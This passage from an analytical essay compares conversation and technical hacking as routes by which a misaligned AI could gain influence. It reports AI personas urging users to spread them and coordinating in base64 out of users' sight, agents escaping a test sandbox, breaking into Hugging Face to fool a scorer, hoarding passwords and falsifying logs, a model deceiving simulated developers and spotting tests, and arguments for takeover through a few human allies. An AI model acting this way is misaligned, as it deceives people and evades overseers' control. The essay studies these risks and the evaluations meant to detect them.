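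The fourth step may matter more than how long any particular model stays available. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personalities, and it offered users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So the campaign influenced later models even though it failed to keep GPT-4o. The harmful part may not have carried over, since OpenAI had by then begun to train against sycophancy. But a developer that wants to keep the warmth people loved, and remove whatever made them unable to part with the model, has to be able to distinguish the two.

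Some users also copied GPT-4o's manner without OpenAI's help, by training substitutes on its answers. If OpenAI published the weights, as BlueBeba asked, the company could no longer retire the model, and its continued use would depend only on how many people wanted to run it.

### Personas that ask people to spread them

The best evidence for something more deliberate comes from Adele Lopez, who searched Reddit by hand for people whose chatbots seemed to be directing them. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas, the characters a model adopts in conversation, that claim to have "awakened" and keep returning to spirals, recursion and their own awareness. She traced most cases to GPT-4o. They were rare before 2025 and multiplied at the start of April, days after the release of GG and weeks before HH.

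The typical user began by posting on the persona's behalf, and soon the persona was writing nearly everything on the account. Many users then took up a project. Some spread "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Some made "spores", files describing one persona in enough detail to recreate it on another model. Others set up forums, wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced the intended kind of persona.

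In one exchange, two personas agreed to write in base64, a standard text encoding that most people can't read. Their users kept copying the messages back and forth, presumably without understanding them. Lopez decoded the conversation and found a plan for spreading the personas, which included job titles for recruits and a schedule of three short posts a day on X, one comment on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium.

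This looks more like an aim than anything else in the record, but a chatbot can produce a plan for almost anything. A persona that kept pressing its user to meet the posting targets, especially after the user had lost interest, would be evidence of an aim. Lopez found the personas' schemes for replacing civilisation "very silly". She thinks the spreading most likely emerged without malicious intent, just as a biological parasite exploits its host without a plan. She is less sure about the return of GPT-4o, which she first put down to luck. She later doubted that explanation, but offered no direct evidence that the model had sought the campaign.

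Her method could not settle the question. She looked for accounts that fitted the pattern and saw mainly what people chose to post, so she cannot say how common the pattern is among GPT-4o's users. In CivAI's later article, she estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project and that about half of the accounts she tracked stopped posting about spirals after August 2025. She says she searched "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, so it is unclear how many cases or accounts either percentage is based on. The decline fits her view that GPT-4o was driving the behaviour, but people also lose interest over time, and subscribers got the model back within days.

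A commenter on Lopez's post thought she had overlooked what people believe. If a man believes that a conscious being is trapped in his chatbot and will die without help, the commenter argued, that belief explains why he posts its appeals. Calling him infected explains as little as an account of Christianity that leaves out what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a persona could exploit people even if they helped it out of kindness. Both may be right, but the commenter's explanation requires only a model that tells people it is conscious, which the chatbots in the delusional chat logs did constantly. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, notes that the talk of parasites has been mostly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

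The strange vocabulary may not come from GPT-4o's aims either. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved ideas to spread among language models. The successful ones often talked about resonance, consciousness and persistence, whatever their message was, much as Lopez's personas did. The researchers picked out these themes by eye, but the similarity suggests that models are especially likely to repeat such language. If so, it would turn up wherever people paste messages from one chatbot into another.

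### Testing GPT-4o for a bias towards AI

A more direct approach is to test which choices GPT-4o favours when the interests of AI systems are at stake. One small test, from a 40-hour project, gave it 20 decisions about AI safety research, ten harmless and ten dangerous, and asked which option it favoured. An answer counted as steering if it argued for the less cautious, more pro-AI option. Each decision appeared in four settings, two presented as a test and two as real use. One setting in each pair included a claim that the answer would affect European regulation.

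In all four settings, GPT-4o argued for the pro-AI choice on some of the dangerous decisions. The test's designer expected a scheming model to do this more in real use, where the answer might have consequences, and less when told it was being tested. GPT-4o instead did it more when told it was being tested (p = 0.028), so the result does not support the idea that it was hiding a preference from its testers.

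It gives little support to any other conclusion. Each setting had 20 answers from a single run, with one exchange per decision. GPT-4o also played the user and judged its own answers. The prompt asked for GPT-4o's opinion, so the test could not show whether the model would try to influence someone who hadn't asked. The options that most reliably counted as pro-AI included simplifying claims and withholding capability scores, which have little to do with whether GPT-4o stays in service.

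The test probably didn't use the model people campaigned for, either. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's, and the test appears to date from that summer or later. The newest fixed version still available was from November 2024, four months before GG.

A better experiment would use GG and have some users say they were sad about its retirement and others say they were glad. A sycophantic model would console the first group and congratulate the second. A model that aimed to stay in service would try to change the second group's minds, and might raise the subject with people who hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI could run this experiment if it has kept the weights. It could also look for the same difference in conversations from the two weeks before 13 February 2026, when real users were telling GPT-4o both things.

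## Conversation compared with technical attack as a route to influence

GPT-4o's supporters kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, but they could not give it money or computers. A misaligned system that needed either might do better to break into the systems that control them. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

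### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, each of which requires the model to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products. It meant to cut most of them off from the internet and from one another, but agents got round both restrictions and used a shared server as a message board.

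METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the string, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents looking for ready-made solutions. According to both accounts, the effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

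The agents were trying to get a passing score, and when one method failed they tried another, as would be expected of a system pursuing a goal. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. So a system can start to accumulate access without seeking power for its own sake, because access helps with almost any task.

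The agents hardly tried to influence people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A typical example of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description. Attempts to influence people may have been rare because OpenAI had given the agents software to attack and nobody to talk to. The investigators could also have missed subtler attempts, because they had too many long transcripts to read themselves and relied on AI agents that were often unreliable.

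### Progress in hacking and in persuasion

The break-in followed a rapid improvement in models' technical skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack rather than find one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed every stage of an attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts. No other model the institute tested had done so even once.

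Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

AI may improve more slowly at persuasion than at technical attack. A program can check within minutes whether an attack on software worked, so developers can train a model on thousands of attempts. To learn whether an argument worked, they have to test it on people, which may take months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, far more computing power in pre-training made models only slightly more persuasive. A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also expects a lag, because human survival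 has long depended on persuading others, so evolution has made people good at persuasion but not at mathematics. The AI won the trials against champion debaters, which counts against this argument, at least for short typed conversations.

### The two routes side by side

| | Technical attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A connection to the target, and a flaw in it | A person who will read or listen |
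| Speed | Hours or days to get in, minutes to take something | Under a minute for a password, probably much longer for an ally |
| Precision | A working attack usually works on every unrepaired copy | Works on some people, and it is hard to predict which |
| How long the gain lasts | Until defenders close the flaw and cancel stolen passwords | Opinions mostly fade, but decisions can stand for years |
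| Traces | Computer logs | Transcripts that may look like ordinary advice |
| How defenders adapt | They repair the software, often late | They become suspicious, unevenly |
| What it gains | Data, money, control of machines | Cooperation, and the authority people hold |

A public chatbot has easier access to people because they start the conversation themselves and tell it about their jobs and problems. But it can't choose who writes to it. Having a billion other users doesn't help it obtain money through a transfer if the only person who can approve the transfer never mentions it.

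Both routes can be fast. Agents found working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers by 12 July. Deceiving somebody can take even less time. NINJIO, a company that sells security training, says the median time between a fraudulent email and the victim entering a password is under 60 seconds.

Conversation is less precise than technical attack, which matters mainly when the attacker has to fool a particular person. Suppose that a deceptive message works on one employee in 20, and that each employee responds independently. An attacker who can use any employee to get into an organisation, and sends the message to 100 of them, has a 99.4% chance of fooling at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). An attacker who has to fool the finance director has a 5% chance. The 95 or so employees who aren't fooled by a mass message may also report it.

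Defenders can end a technical intrusion, but a capable attacker may find another way in. OpenAI finished rebuilding its shared server on 8 July, closed the route that agents had used to gain extra privileges and cancelled their credentials, but agents were back on the internet that same day. Most of the effect of a single conversation on someone's opinion fades within months, even if nobody tries to reverse it. But actions people take while they are persuaded, such as signing a contract or releasing a model, can have effects that last much longer.

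Records help only if the right people read them in time. An internal team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with the server's failure in July did not know this. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, it discovered that its own agents were responsible. The agents also tried to cover their tracks. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false records of what a command had done, though all of these were small tests.

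A break-in violates a rule that a program can check, such as who may log in to a server. A chatbot may steer someone towards a bad decision without violating any such rule, even if the whole conversation is recorded.

Defenders can repair software, despite the common claim that it stays vulnerable while people learn, but they are slow to do it. PT Security's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. People do adapt. Reuters' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025) reports that fake recruiters had become so common in the industry that applicants routinely checked whether an offer came from Pyongyang. But a year later, the same trick worked on an engineer at the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

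Technical attack and conversation differ most in what an AI can gain from them. The agents at Hugging Face obtained some private data and many passwords, but an AI couldn't use passwords to persuade a regulator to approve a drug or a company's board to keep a model in service. Conversation can sometimes secure both decisions like these and access to computer systems, because someone who trusts an AI may give it a password.

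### An agent that attacked a gatekeeper's reputation

No documented case comparable to the Hugging Face break-in involves a chatbot pursuing an aim of its own by talking to the public. The closest case, in February 2026, involved one person. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and telling him to "judge the code, not the coder". Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh calling this an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning someone who controls what goes into software that many others rely on.

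The attack seems to have served an aim, since the agent was trying to get its code accepted. It is less clear how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. A reader of *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. The agent's operator later came forward and called it a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up on the Longterm Wiki. The operator said the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, but did not explain why it kept running for six days after the post appeared.

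It was a clumsy attempt at persuasion, and Shambaugh found it both amusing and alarming. Like HH's flattery, it became known because it was crude and public. A system that won over a gatekeeper with friendly private messages might never be discovered, so the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against subversion through conversation than it would be against hacking. It is still some evidence, because researchers and reporters have searched a great many chat logs for harm and have mostly found chatbots reinforcing what users already believed.

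### Reaching the public

An AI system trying to shift public opinion could produce any amount of text, but it would also need people to read it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI let propagandists write more and translate better but did not get their material in front of people in a believable way.

OpenAI scores the campaigns it finds from 1 to 6 for impact, and few score above 2. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two exceptions: a Russian campaign in Latin America, which scored 5, and an Iranian campaign about the war with the United States, which scored 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

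The Iranian operators tried two methods, so their campaign allows a rough comparison. They used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and pitched long articles to editors. Almost 100 of these articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The second method worked better because the outlets already had audiences, though many of the articles still got little visible reaction.

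The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote most of its material in good faith. The operators also faked leaked documents and audio recordings. In one recording, an employee of Bolivia's state water company appeared to warn that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes another scheme, in which the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and got at least one school to hold an event about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish news report about the event led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban.

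An official denial shows that officials had heard a claim and took it seriously, but not that the public believed it. OpenAI also learned much of this from progress reports that the Russians had written with ChatGPT for their superiors, and it found that the Russians sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, thought AI had made a real difference to the Iranians, because their articles read well enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But OpenAI judged overall that the campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier.

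These cases are a good guide to what a system would face if it escaped onto the internet without any users, but not to the position of ChatGPT, which already has a larger audience than any newspaper. A system with that audience would have difficulty pushing a billion people the same way without any of them comparing screenshots, as users did with HH.

### A few able allies

A misaligned AI might not need to persuade the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it could instead choose a few ambitious people and help them gain power. Lenin and Hitler took over countries with ordinary human abilities, so a system that could advise such people and find them followers would need to be only slightly more persuasive than they were. It could back several candidates, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay presents this method as a minimum and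 says a superintelligence would probably have faster ones.

In a quieter version of the argument, the system wins the trust of whoever runs an AI company. The author thinks such people would be unusually easy to convince, because they reached their positions by expecting AI to turn out well and people tend to think highly of things they helped to create. By gaining control of the company this way, the system could plant spyware in the software the company's models write, which runs almost everywhere, and reach close to a billion people through the company's chatbot.

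The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who believed that there is something like an efficient market for power. In the friend's view, any easy way to gain power would already be in use or guarded against, and people who notice something strange push back. The author replies that revolutions happen anyway, often in a crisis, and that a patient system could wait for a crisis or help cause one. The system would also depend less on luck if it could make many attempts.

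But each additional attempt also risks exposure. Suppose that each person the system approaches has a 1% chance of becoming a useful ally and a 2% chance of reporting it in a way that ends the whole effort. If the system continues until one of these happens, it gains an ally before being exposed only one time in three, however many people it approaches. If the two chances were reversed, it would succeed two times in three. Approaching many people therefore helps only if failed approaches go unreported. They might go unreported if the system approaches people who are already attached to it, or if its approaches are hard to distinguish from normal conversation.

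Another objection, from a commenter, is that rivals will have persuasive AI too. If everyone can campaign better, more people will compete for power, and power may end up more evenly spread. A reply in the same discussion was that the best systems are extremely expensive, so the few who own them could gain an even larger advantage. Which is right probably depends on the setting. In an election, voters hear both sides, and much of the persuasion may cancel out. A manager who consults one assistant all day hears no opposing side, and if she asks a second assistant, it may have learned the same bias from similar training.

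The objection that power exercised through other people is limited is harder to answer. Even a dictator depends on generals, officials and workers who can obstruct him. The essay replies that twentieth-century dictators could still order the building of whatever they needed, including nuclear weapons, and that AI surveillance would make disobedience harder. A commenter then asked what a system with extraordinary persuasive power would do with it if it still needed human beings to run a civilisation, and how the result would differ from a chief executive persuading everyone to live by his values. Someone answered that the system would convince people that AI was safe, speed up the production of robots that could replace them, and only then take over.

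That answer concedes that the system would depend on people's cooperation until machines could do their work, which might take years. During that time, the system would have to keep many people convinced while they learned more about what it was doing. An AI company's leader is also less powerful than the essay assumes, because engineers, directors and governments can all refuse to go along, though they don't always do so. OpenAI released HH because the numbers were encouraging, despite its own specialists' doubts. A misaligned system that wanted a leader's trust might likewise be more successful by behaving well in tests than by arguing.

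The persuasion trials bear mostly on mass influence. They measure average shifts among strangers with no particular power, and an average shift of ten points might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. That difference would matter a great deal to a system that needed to influence one particular engineer. GPT-4o's defenders are an intermediate case, a small, devoted minority who publicly pressured a company. Few of them could have given the model access to anything. One commenter on the essay suspected that the engineers and security experts most useful to a system are also among the least likely to grow attached to one, but this was only an impression based on people the commenter had come across.

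Direct evidence about targeted influence comes mainly from fraud and espionage, and it suggests that a system would need less than the essay claims. The Russian research centre's staff did not have to believe in Russia's cause or even know that they were serving it. Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam* describes hackers who recruited freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh to conduct job interviews with their targets. These freelancers also did not know whom they worked for. A system that could pay people would not have to inspire them. In both cases, though, human organisers ran the scheme and dealt with problems.

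### Attacks that combine the two routes

The largest theft on record shows how little persuasion an attack may need once it has technical skill behind it. On 29 October 2026 hackers took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, whose account of the theft appears in Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). It took almost five months to prepare:

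- In June, an employee on the team that builds Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its customers' money, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with and promoted through an advertisement. Binance found out and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
- In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had interviews with an invented company, including a video meeting with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded malicious code from it.
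- On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines.
- On 29 October, they used one developer's computer and the other's password to start the theft. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes and were still taking money almost four hours later.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. No misaligned AI was involved, but one could use the same method, in which conversation gets the attacker past a person and software carries out the rest of the attack. The engineer only had to trust a recruiter long enough to download a file, which required no lasting change of belief and no action that felt important. Of the five conditions for influence through conversation, the hardest to meet, judging by the persuasion trials, is that the change lasts.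 A combined attack like this one almost removes that condition, and the person has to take only a very small action.

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, studied more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of them and through misused passwords or other credentials in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. This was the first time in the survey's 19 years that software flaws were the most common way in, according to Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

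Deceiving a person was central to about 16% of breaches, according to NINJIO's summary of the same survey. People discussing human weakness often cite a much larger figure, 62%, but it includes every breach in which people played some part, even by mistake. The 16% is probably the better guide, though it may be somewhat low because thieves will have obtained some of the stolen passwords by deceiving people earlier. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) adds that attackers increasingly approach people by voice and on their phones. These figures all predate Mythos Preview, so the share of attacks that rely on software flaws may have risen since.

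A combined attack can also use persuasion on other AI agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and gave it six minutes. False urgency is one of the manipulative techniques that Akbulut and colleagues looked for in conversations with people. As companies let AI agents approve payments and change software on their employees' behalf, the agents may be easier for a misaligned system to persuade than the employees are.

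## Detecting and limiting manipulation in conversation

OpenAI withdrew HH within days because one reply was often enough to show what was wrong with it. Subtler influence is harder to spot, because a chatbot can make someone steadily surer of a mistaken belief without writing a sentence that looks harmful by itself. That person will probably also rate the conversation well, as Claude's users tended to do when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

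The damage may also build up over weeks, but most safety checks look at one reply or one conversation. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 gave better mental health advice but could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

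### A tilt that appears only in aggregate

Suppose many people ask a chatbot which of two equally good pension funds to choose. A fair chatbot would recommend each fund half the time, but this one recommends fund A 52% of the time. No single answer is wrong, but if ten million people ask and follow the advice, the tilt puts an extra 200,000 of them into fund A.

An auditor would need about 4,900 answers to the same question to have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt this small, at the usual 5% significance level. She would also have to know that the funds were equally good. Nobody can say what a neutral model would answer on immigration, or on how far to trust AI companies, so there she could only compare one model with another. That takes about 9,800 answers from each and would miss a tilt that both models share.

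She also has to choose which subjects to test. If she tested 1,000 subjects on which the model was fair, about 50 would look tilted by chance. Repeating the test on those 50 would clear nearly all of them, so anyone who can run the model cheaply can handle the false positives. Thinking of the right subject is harder, and harder still if the model leans only when it talks to certain people.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

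A sycophancy benchmark sends a model a fixed set of messages and counts how often it endorses a mistake or praises poor work. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Such a test is inexpensive to run and would probably have caught HH. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained to mislead a few vulnerable users often passed similar tests. A sycophancy score also misses influence through disagreement, such as a chatbot talking a woman out of her sensible plan to see a doctor.

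Developers can get closer to real use by having another model play the user. OpenAI did this for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model in September. The simulated users tried to draw GPT-6 Astra into bad replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance over long conversations, and OpenAI assessed every reply, not just the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. OpenAI built the test from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores do not estimate how often the model gives bad replies in ordinary use.

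The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a chatbot that gradually weakened someone's judgement through 50 compliant replies would score 100%. Also, a simulated user can only imitate growing attached to a chatbot.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not treat the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model performed about as well on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention obstacles it had met while working.

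Replaying real tasks makes a test more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write the next turn. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of these tasks, and OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. A company could do the same with conversations about health or money, much as *DelusionEval* did with delusional ones, but it would not learn how the person would have answered the new reply.

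In one of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, the model turned to deceiving people to finish a task. The UK's AI Security Institute placed it in simulated cybersecurity exercises where someone had apparently left internet access on by accident. It sometimes attacked outside software projects, including by inventing identities to deceive developers and by making honest contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. It carried out attacks of some kind in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

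These counts cover every kind of malicious action, so deception of people may have been rarer. The people and projects were also simulated, and the model often considered that possibility. Still, when GPT-6 Astra had developers to deal with, it sometimes tried to gain their trust in order to deceive them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had hardly tried to deceive anyone, possibly because they had nobody to talk to.

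### Whether a model will try to persuade

A different kind of test ignores success and counts attempts. FAR.AI, a research organisation, developed the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, describe. No ethical trial could try to talk real people into terrorism, and an attempt that fails with one person may succeed with another. The test works like this:

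1. The researchers pick one of 600 statements. There are 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control (such as "You should grant me root access to the system") and clearly harmful acts, such as torture or human trafficking.
2. They instruct the model under test to persuade the user of the statement.
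3. GPT-4o plays a user who starts with little belief in it, between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100.
4. The two talk for three rounds.
5. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, marks each of the model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not. A separate program identifies refusals.

The judge agreed with the majority view of three researchers on 84% of messages, and on 77% of those about clearly harmful acts. It was much worse at grading how hard a model was trying on a three-level scale, matching the level the researchers had requested from GPT-4o just 58% of the time. APE therefore records only whether there was an attempt.

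The first results, in August 2025, were poor. GPT-4o tried to persuade on a majority of the clearly harmful topics. In February 2026 Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models and found a wide gap between companies:

| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025 test) | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (earlier model, for comparison) | 35% |
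| GPT-5.1 | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | about 25% |

All three companies have since released newer models. The results still show that a developer can train a model to refuse almost all of these requests, but that the improvement may not last. Google acted quickly on the first findings. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's next version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts. Gemini 3 Pro then reversed that gain.

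The near-zero scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 apply only to the clearly harmful topics. On conspiracy theories and statements that would weaken human control, both models refused only 15% to 20% of the time. The statements about control are more relevant to misalignment than those about torture, because a misaligned system trying to get access to a computer would argue for that access.

APE also tells every model to persuade, so it measures obedience and doesn't show whether a model would try to persuade anyone unasked. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapts the test by removing the instruction and counting how often the model argues for a claim that the user has just doubted. That is closer to what a misaligned chatbot would do. So far the researchers have applied the adapted test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and it misses cases where a model argues against a claim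 without being asked.

### Disagreement between tests

A company that reports one reassuring persuasion score may have picked a test that suits its model. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. The tests included OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which the model plays a con artist asking for donations, and a test of honest arguments for eating less meat. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 means the tests rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

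Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement between tests. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, so a highly persuasive model that declined to play a con artist ranked alongside one that tried and failed. They estimate that refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter. Agreement also depended on the kind of task. Tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with each other, but tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a score reflects both ability and willingness, and is a poor guide to behavior in other settings. A low score from a model that refused is therefore weak protection, because the model would still have the ability if someone got round its refusals.

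### Trials with people and monitoring of real use

Researchers need human participants to test whether manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot show this, because an attempt succeeds only if it changes someone's view or behaviour. But researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm, and a trial that lasts minutes will miss what happens over months.

Trials also need enough participants. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said the model used manipulative techniques more than earlier models, but that it had seen no evidence of greater success. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margins of error were so wide that this result was not statistically significant. They think Gemini 3 Pro probably is more effective. That is a fair reading of the averages,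 but the data are also consistent with no change, so the trial is too imprecise to be reassuring.

Monitoring can cover real users and long periods, as Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations partly did. OpenAI now searches ChatGPT conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and for some risks its "safety context" combines warning signs from several conversations with the same person. With GPT-6 Astra, it also began monitoring the public's use of the model for misalignment. OpenAI describes that system as covering all use of tools, such as running code or operating a browser, so it may not cover conversations without tools, such as one in which the model gives bad advice about a marriage.

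If the monitoring were extended to advice, it would be hard to decide what to flag. OpenAI acknowledges that even when a model takes actions, a monitor that sees only those actions may be unable to tell subtle sabotage from an honest mistake. Reading the model's reasoning can help, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

A company could learn more by running its A/B tests for several months. Longer tests could show whether the new model was making people lonelier or more deluded than the old one, without anyone having to recognise the manipulation in a transcript. They would not reveal a bias that both models shared.

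### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks before releasing a model. Persuasion was on the list until 15 April 2025, nine days before HH began to reach the public. OpenAI said the revised framework covered only severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

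This reasoning has some merit. Most shifts in opinion fade, and nobody has a reliable test for a level of persuasiveness that could kill thousands. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have stopped HH either, since OpenAI had rated the original GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion and released it, as the old rules allowed. But the alternatives OpenAI named mostly concern people who misuse a chatbot, and do little about a chatbot that misleads people because of how OpenAI trained it. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and declared its love for a journalist, OpenAI's staff discussed how misaligned models might manipulate people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

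OpenAI has not restored persuasion to its tracked categories. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists these as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions" with them, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The wording allows for influence that builds up, but the threshold contains no numbers, so Google has wide discretion in deciding when a model has crossed it. Google also wrote the threshold mainly to address misuse.

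In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised the risk of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. That was a reasonable description of the science, given how little the tests agree, but it did not limit the risk.

### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, subject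 to the same harm condition.

Sycophancy fits these rules badly. A man who already planned to open a restaurant would have trouble proving that the chatbot's praise changed his decision. The word "purposefully" may also exclude behavior that nobody intended, even though the Act covers unintended effects. Someone with psychosis who stopped taking medication after a chatbot encouraged it would have a stronger case, because the harm is plainly significant and the clause on disability might apply.

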